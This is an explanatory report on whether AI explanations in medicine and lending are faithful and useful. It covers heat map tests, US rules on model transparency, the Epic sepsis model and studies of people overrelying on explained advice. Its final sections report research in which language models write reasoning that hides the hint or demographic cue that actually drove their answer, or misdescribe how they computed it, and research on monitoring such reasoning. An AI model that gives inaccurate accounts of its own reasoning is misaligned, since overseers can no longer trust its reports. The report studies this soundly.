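Of the 104 products, 59% were triage products, which flag urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. These don't mark the image or otherwise explain the flag, so at least about 60 products offered no explanation. Among the rest, the most common explanation by far was the location of a finding. Five products described a finding in words (for example, as "round"), five gave a measurement such as its size, and one showed similar cases from its training data. None offered a counterfactual, which here would be a copy of the image altered just enough to change the model's answer.

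The survey looked at explanations from the user's point of view, so it counted detection boxes and heat maps together as locations. The number of products with a post hoc explanation must therefore be smaller than the number that show a location. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices of all kinds has since passed 1,000, so the proportions may have changed.

### Testing heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heat map should look very different from the original. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers.

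In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and some methods again produced much the same maps as before. They noted that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. This is worrying for medicine because a crisp outline of the heart and ribs could easily convince a radiologist that the model had looked at the right things. Passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favour, because it shows that the map depends on the model but not that the map describes the model well.

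Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this test and three others to eight heat map methods on chest X-rays. They also measured how well each map located the disease, compared with a network trained to locate it. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Location score, eight heat map methods | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
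| Location score, network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Heat map methods that failed the randomisation test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The remaining tests checked whether a heat map stayed similar when the researchers retrained the same network or used a different one. Every method failed at least one of the four tests.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. They also had other radiologists mark the same images to measure how closely people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did especially badly on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and it did worse when the model was less confident in its diagnosis, which is when a doctor would most want help.

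Both studies are good evidence that doctors shouldn't use these heat maps to find a lesion, but weaker evidence about whether the maps accurately reflect how the model works. A map that misses the lesion may be wrong about the model, or it may correctly show that the model's output depended on another part of the image.

### A framework from FDA scientists

*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by scientists at the FDA's centre for medical devices, separates these questions. It proposes four criteria and a scorecard for reporting the results. The scientists tried out the first three criteria on two heat map methods.

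| Criterion | What it asks | One way to test it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the explanation stay similar when the image changes slightly? | Rotate the image or lower the radiation dose | Maps fluctuated notably while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Does it match what an expert would point to? | Measure its overlap with the lesion | Ablation CAM did significantly better than Eigen CAM |
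| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Does it match how the model works? | Randomise the model's weights or remove the highlighted area | Ablation CAM did better |
| Usefulness | Does it help a clinician do the task? | Have clinicians work with and without it | Not tested |

The scientists used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with real patients. The model had learned to detect lesions with a 7 mm radius, and they tested it on lesions of 5 mm to make the task harder.

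Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM both produce heat maps without using gradients. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each removal affects the prediction. Eigen CAM highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps without checking how that pattern affects the prediction, so its lower faithfulness is unsurprising.

One of their illustrations shows how hard faithfulness is to judge. The scientists removed the most highlighted area from two images and ran the model again, and neither prediction changed. One heat map also barely changed, which they took as a sign of lower fidelity, while the other changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. But both maps would do badly on a measure like comprehensiveness, because removing the area they highlighted didn't change the prediction.

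The order of the tests could also cause trouble, because a method has to pass on consistency and plausibility before anyone tests its fidelity. Suppose a model tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information printed in the background of the image. A faithful heat map would highlight the print and score badly on plausibility. The scientists give this example and recommend judging fidelity and plausibility independently. A developer who followed their sequence strictly might discard the heat map that revealed the flaw.

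The framework has no pass marks, so developers would have to set and justify their own for each use. The framework also isn't FDA policy, so manufacturers don't have to fill in the scorecard.

### What a clinician sees beside a risk score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a supplier of health record software, sells hospitals a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes from vital signs, test results, past diagnoses, medication orders and other data. The patient's record can show the score and the factors that contributed most to it. For a hypothetical patient, a nurse might see a score of 8, with fast breathing, a high white blood cell count and a new order for antibiotics listed as the main factors.

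The first version of the model was a logistic regression, so the software could read each factor's contribution directly from the model's weights. A list of these contributions can be completely faithful to the model once someone has chosen a reference point, but it doesn't show whether the score is any good.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 63%, below the 76% to 83% Epic had told customers to expect.

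At an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught some patients whom doctors had been slow to treat with antibiotics, but these made up 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. That may explain some of the false alarms, but changing the threshold can't raise the AUC.

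Some of the model's apparent accuracy may also have come from the doctors' own judgment. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well because doctors give antibiotics to patients they already suspect of having an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found an AUC of 62% when they counted scores from any time before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion, the model performed about as well as chance.

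Epic revised the model in 2022. According to Ross's *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms* (2022), the company began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The Michigan figures therefore don't apply to the newer version. If each hospital trains its own copy, good results at one hospital are weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

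### The federal model card

A hospital considering the sepsis model would have wanted to know what it predicted, which data it used and how it had performed elsewhere. In January 2024, ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, published a rule called HTI-1 that required suppliers to provide this kind of information (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HTI-1 as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

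From January 2025, a supplier of certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which ONC called source attributes. They covered:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its output, its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits, and uses to avoid
- the training data and the input features
- how the developer had tested it for validity and fairness, and the results
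- how the developer would monitor and update it

Suppliers also had to manage the risks of these tools. None of these measures explained individual scores. For example, a nurse could look up how often the sepsis model was right, but not why it had flagged a particular patient.

### How ONC removed the requirement

In December 2025, less than a year after the model card requirement took effect, ONC proposed dropping it in a rule called HTI-5. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes ONC's main reasons in a letter opposing the change. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. It said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at even one attribute. It also wrote that the expected benefits hadn't appeared, that other technology companies working in healthcare faced no such requirement,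 and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

Hospitals may have used the cards even though evidence of this is lacking. The requirement was new, and a committee that read a card before buying a tool would have had little reason to publish the fact. But supporters of the cards had little evidence that anyone used them.

California's came partly from an inquiry it began in August 2022 into hospitals' use of commercial algorithms. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they generally couldn't see how the models worked. The California Department of Justice also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important, and the coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This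 is decent evidence that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't show that the federal cards gave it to them in a form they could use.

The final HTI-5 rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it removed only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still went ahead with its plan to drop the model card. The deleted provisions include the source attributes, the duty to manage a tool's risks and the duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, only part of which comes from dropping the model card.

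Most public comments on the model card opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. Some commenters argued that ONC had the wrong reader in mind, because the cards were mainly for the teams that buy, approve and monitor a hospital's software. This seems right, since it would be strange for a doctor to look up a model's training data during a shift, just as a loan officer doesn't reread the validation report before each decision.

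Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who can test the model. Federal civil rights rules still require hospitals to look for discrimination in the decision tools they use, and hospitals will now have to do so without a guaranteed right to the vendor's information.

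### When the FDA reviews the software

In removing the card, ONC argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the civil rights rules. But the FDA doesn't review all of the software in a health record. Since 2016, US law has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
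- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that produces heat maps fails the first condition because it analyses images. Whether risk scores meet the conditions depends largely on the fourth. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended that developers describe the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and its test results in plain language. It also said that people can't properly review a recommendation in an emergency, and gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a medical device. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance.

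The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency had treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The independent review test remains because Congress wrote it into the statute.

The exemption lets explanation replace an FDA review of safety and performance. This makes sense if the software applies a published guideline, since a doctor can look up the guideline and check that it fits the patient. It makes less sense for a statistical model. A doctor can confirm that a patient is breathing fast, but not that fast breathing deserves the weight the model gives it. The doctor would need evidence that the model's predictions are accurate.

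### Whether good test results make explanations unnecessary

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should rely on rigorous testing instead of explanations of individual outputs. A heat map may show that the lower left lung influenced a model's output, but not whether the influence came from pneumonia or a harmless shadow. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that it came from whatever they would have looked for. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective.

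The Epic model supports their argument. Its list of factors could have been perfectly faithful, and it would still have taken an outside study to show that the model missed most cases. A Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment in six states is a smaller example. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review raised the figure to 84%, according to records described by Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. Some of those may have been borderline cases that the AI was right to leave to clinicians, but the approval rates were enough to show that its outputs deserved a closer look, even without an explanation of them.

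A model can pass its tests and still be seriously flawed if the tests share the flaw. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered this in 2019, found that it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Anyone who tested it only on costs would therefore have missed the bias. To find it, they would have needed to know what the model predicted and ask whether that was the right thing to predict.

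Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 93% on new images from the same two systems and 82% on images from a third. The network had apparently learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one of them. Testing at a third hospital revealed the drop, and heat maps helped to explain it by showing that the network used the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

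These examples pose only a limited challenge to Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model and object mainly to using them to justify a decision about one patient. Someone who studies hundreds of heat maps may notice that many highlight the same marker, even if some maps are wrong, but a doctor with a single map can't tell whether it is wrong.

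Some explanations of single outputs could still be useful at the bedside. If the sepsis model lists a new antibiotic order as its main reason, the doctor who wrote the order can see that the alert adds little to what she already suspected. She can tell because the order, unlike a red patch on an X-ray, has a clear meaning and a source she knows.

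## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

A doctor who sees her own antibiotic order listed beside a sepsis score could discount the alert, but she might not. Several experiments have measured what people do when shown explanations from models that are sometimes wrong.

Some of these experiments measure trust, or how reliable people think the model is, and others measure average accuracy, or how often people reach the right answer with its help. Neither measure shows how often people reject the model's output when it is wrong, which is what a bank or hospital usually wants a human reviewer to do.

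An explanation can raise trust and average accuracy while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose a model makes the correct recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications. Without an explanation, a loan officer accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions. With an explanation, she agrees with the model more often, accepting 78 of the correct recommendations and rejecting only 5 of the wrong ones. She now makes 83 correct decisions, so the tool looks like a success, but she misses 15 of the model's errors instead of 10.

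*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that most earlier studies in which explanations helped used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. People could therefore become more accurate just by agreeing with the AI more often, without getting better at catching its errors. Few medical studies collect the data needed to distinguish these two effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only five that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

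### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests, published in JAMA in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six came with an AI prediction, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

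Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained a model to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

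| What clinicians saw | Change from 73% baseline accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice it. The heat maps correctly showed that the models were using the wrong part of the image, so a more faithful explanation method wouldn't have solved the problem.

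Lack of training may be part of the reason. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know AI models could be systematically biased, and someone who doesn't expect a flaw may not see highlighted bones as a warning. The study didn't test whether training would help. It was also an online survey, so its results may not hold for clinicians who use the same model every day, who might learn its weaknesses or stop looking at the heat maps.

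Heat maps may not add much when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies using classification tasks, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but the explanations weren't the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

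### Written explanations

Written explanations are easier to read than heat maps, and language models can produce them for any prediction, right or wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose a medicine for each of 15 patients, with advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time. Adding GPT-4o's reasoning to the advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

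The explanations therefore raised average accuracy by about 3.3 points. If those two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time, but they would always make its errors harder to catch.

Telling people how sure the AI was didn't solve this problem. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues think that a fluent explanation removed the doubt that the probabilities had raised.

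In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles with help from an AI. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

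| People and explanation | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, written reasoning | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Public, written reasoning | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Public, similar images | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Public, heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 |

*Effects are in percentage points, compared with people who saw the AI's advice without that explanation. The figures for the public are differences between group averages.*

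The explanations that helped people most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more likely to agree with it.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The AI's wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. But the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

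The best recent result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

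Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures give little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain answer. GPT-4 was also right in about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

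A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to reading a loan file. The 320 online participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person's income was above a threshold or, for students, whether they would pass a course. Written explanations made participants follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no significant effect on their accuracy. Unlike loan officers, participants learned the right answer after every case.

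### Loan officers

Field experiments in lending are more encouraging. In Lu, Wang and Zhang's *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators of small loans made an initial decision on their own, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The final decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

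According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the rationale increased this benefit when evaluators had rich information about the applicant and reduced it when they had little. A likely reason is that someone who knows little about an applicant has nothing to compare the rationale with, and can only judge whether it sounds convincing.

In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale made them better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they didn't disagree much more often. They did best when they overrode the algorithm because the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

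Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Only evaluators who had both extensive information and explanations reduced defaults compared with the machine alone. These evaluators noticed connections between facts that they had previously overlooked.

These experiments used working evaluators and real loan applications, so they are better evidence about lending than tests on online volunteers. But the loans were small and the research teams overlapped. A mortgage underwriter or an insurance adjuster may have far more or far less information, and much less time per case.

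People also have to be willing to look at the explanation. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A lender that pays its staff by repayment rates could therefore discourage them from using an explainability tool, even a good one.

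### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that over-reliance depends on how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the way out of a maze. Solving a large maze takes a while, but checking a marked route is quick. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it.

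Anyone can verify the answer to a maze on the spot, but a loan officer can't verify a 14% risk of default by looking harder at the file. She can sometimes easily check part of the explanation, if she has something to check it against. Lu's evaluators had other facts about the applicant, and Chan's participants had a view about which factors were acceptable. An easy check isn't always enough, though. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had medical knowledge that should have made them suspicious of highlighted bones, and most of them still didn't benefit.

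When people see the AI's advice may matter too. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing it and others after. Seeing the advice first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors who got written explanations, this share rose by 19 percentage points. But deciding first takes longer, so a hospital that bought software to save time may not want to require it.

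### What commercial products let people check

Many explainability tools sold to banks, insurers and hospitals make it easier to check the facts behind an output, but not the output itself.

| What the user sees | Quick to check | Still hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a credit score | Whether the income or late payment on file is correct | Whether the predicted risk is right |
| Premium from a table of factors | The arithmetic, and whether the accident happened | Whether an accident should raise the price by half |
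| Claim summary with links to the file | Whether the file supports each statement | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
| Box around a suspected lesion | Whether the marked area looks abnormal | Whether the software missed a lesion elsewhere |
| Heat map on a scan | Whether the colour is in a relevant place | Whether the model used that area for a good reason |
| Factors behind a sepsis score | Whether the measurements are correct | Whether the patient is developing sepsis |

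Checking the facts in an explanation can reveal some errors. If a typing error has cut an applicant's income by a factor of ten, an explanation that lists income may help the officer notice it. But it would not help her notice that a model gives income the wrong weight. The adjuster whose summary omits a doctor's letter is in a worse position, because every statement in the summary could be accurate.

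Vendors could test whether their screens help people by inserting known errors and counting how many users catch.

### Validators and planted faults

A validator has several advantages over a loan officer in catching a model's errors. She has days or weeks instead of minutes, she can look at thousands of cases, and her job is to find faults. Her suspicions are also easier to test. Nobody can tell today whether an applicant will default, but a validator who suspects that predicted risk falls beyond six late payments can change six late payments to seven in some records and rerun the model.

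Studies of technical users give little reason to assume that the tools reveal faults by themselves. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or additive models to look for common problems in a dataset and a model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The additive models were interpretable by design, so a bank doesn't avoid this problem just by replacing post hoc explanations with interpretable models.

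In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in image models. Some explanation methods responded to a model's reliance on the background of an image. But participants who were asked to pick out defective models failed to identify the defects from the attributions and mostly judged by the models' predictions.

In a 2022 paper on spurious patterns, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods help users find a model's fault when they don't know in advance what it is. The methods were ineffective, especially for faults that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a sound model relied on a spurious pattern, which could lead a validator to waste time on a fault that doesn't exist.

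These studies tested data scientists and research volunteers, not bank validators or outside auditors, who also have checklists, colleagues and the results of other tests. A bank could test how its own staff compare by making three copies of a credit model, reversing the effect of late payments in one, adding a stand-in for race to another and leaving the third unchanged. Some validators could use the explainability tool while others could only run the model. The bank could then count the faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises.

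## What regulated firms can explain about language models

A bank can plant a fault in a copy of its own credit model because its staff know where to find the effect of late payments. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to produce text, one small piece at a time. Whatever it has learned about late payments is spread across billions of numbers, so there is no single setting for staff to change. The bank usually can't copy the model either, because a supplier runs it and sells access.

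### Why attribution fits text poorly

SHAP needs a number to divide and a list of features to divide it among. A credit model supplies both. A language model that reads a loan file takes in thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns several paragraphs.

Single tokens make poor features because their meaning depends on their neighbours. If the tool removes "not" from "The applicant has not missed a payment", the sentence means the opposite, and if it removes "missed", the sentence makes no sense. An attribution might give one word a large share in the applicant's favour and the other a large share against her, but neither share would be a reason for the decision. The tool could instead treat each document in her file as one feature. Six documents have only 64 combinations, but the result might show only that the bank statements mattered most, not which line in them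 mattered.

The output is also a problem. Some tools explain the probability that the next token is a particular word, such as "refuse", if the supplier discloses that probability. This explains only one word of the answer, and each word depends on the words before it. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, another option is to run it repeatedly and count how often the model recommends refusal. Running each of the 64 combinations 20 times takes 1,280 runs for one applicant.

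Agents are even harder to explain. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases and calculators, and chooses each step based on the earlier results. Suppose a lender's agent reads an applicant's bank statements, orders her credit report, calculates her income and recommends a decision. In the first step it overlooks her second account, so it calculates only half her income. An attribution of the last step would correctly identify low income as the reason for the recommendation, but it wouldn't help anyone find the mistake. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that when several agents share a process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a flawed decision can spread.

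### What vendors sell instead

Vendors now offer logs, citations, automated grades and the model's own written reasoning. None of these directly shows what caused an answer.

Amazon's documentation for Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents, describes a trace that lists each prompt, each tool the agent used and what the tool returned. A reviewer could see from such a trace that the lender's agent had opened only one of the two accounts, but not why. The trace also includes a rationale that the model writes, so a reader can easily mistake a justification for part of the record of events.

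Citations are justifications that a person can check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a feature in 2025 that links statements in an answer to passages in the customer's documents. The software copies the quoted text from the document, so the passage always exists. Endex, which sells a research agent to financial firms, said in Anthropic's announcement that the feature had cut invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to zero, though a customer's endorsement in a product launch is weak evidence. Abridge sells hospitals software that drafts notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, and the doctor can select part of a note to see the part of the transcript that supports it.

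A passage can support a statement without having caused it, because the model may have produced the statement from what it learned in training and then found a passage to match. Wallat and colleagues found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2024) that up to 57% of the citations from the model they studied were unfaithful in this sense. This may not matter to an adjuster who only wants to know whether a claim summary is accurate, but it should matter to a validator who wants to know what the model relied on.

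Automated grading records the result of a test. Microsoft's groundedness evaluator, for example, asks a second language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the source documents support an answer, and to give a reason. That reason explains the rating, not how the first model produced the answer. Fiddler, the monitoring company in the FinRegLab study, sells a similar score called "faithfulness", which measures whether an answer sticks to the documents rather than whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. A refusal could get a perfect score because the file supports every sentence, even if the applicant's name had changed the decision.

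Grading is still useful, because no bank can afford to pay people to read every answer. But banks also need people to check a sample, since the grader may miss the same things as the model it grades.

The model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the text it produces while working towards an answer. It looks most like an explanation of what caused the answer, and sometimes it is one. But OpenAI and Anthropic have often given customers only a summary of this text, so a bank may have to rely on a summary of reasoning that might not have explained the answer accurately.

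### Whether written reasoning matches what determined the answer

The best-known test appears in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

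The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer who takes length as a sign of care would be misled. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints on pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that consistently answers yes to both must be arguing for at least one answer that it didn't reach by comparing the rivers.

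| Model | Pairs with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very poor in the first study and nearly perfect in the second, mainly because the two percentages measure different things. Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, most of which contained nothing to prompt a contradiction.

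In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that when a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the model's reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. This makes written reasoning fairly good evidence about a long calculation. It is weaker evidence about whether a name or postcode influenced a lending decision, because either can do so without any written working.

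In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen CVs that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic context, such as a description of the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. A bank that read the reasoning behind thousands of similar credit decisions could wrongly conclude that race had played no part.

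Suppliers have since replaced most of these models. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which included GPT-5, OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and that a monitor with access to the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions. That is a good reason to keep the reasoning on file, but reasoning can help a monitor catch a lot of misbehaviour without fully explaining any one decision. A bank can run the hint test on its current model, because the test requires only changing the prompt and reading the reply.

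### What researchers can see inside a model

Researchers who have access to a model's internals can look for causes directly. A language model contains many neurons, simple units that each become more or less active depending on the text. For years the standard view was that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the neurons' activity into parts that each match a single concept more closely, then traced how those parts affected each other and the output.

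Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of pieces estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers showed that this explanation was wrong, which they could not have done from the text alone.

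The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Explaining even a prompt of a few dozen words could take an expert hours, and a loan file has thousands of words. The second network also only approximates the first, so its explanations may be unfaithful, like any other post hoc explanation.

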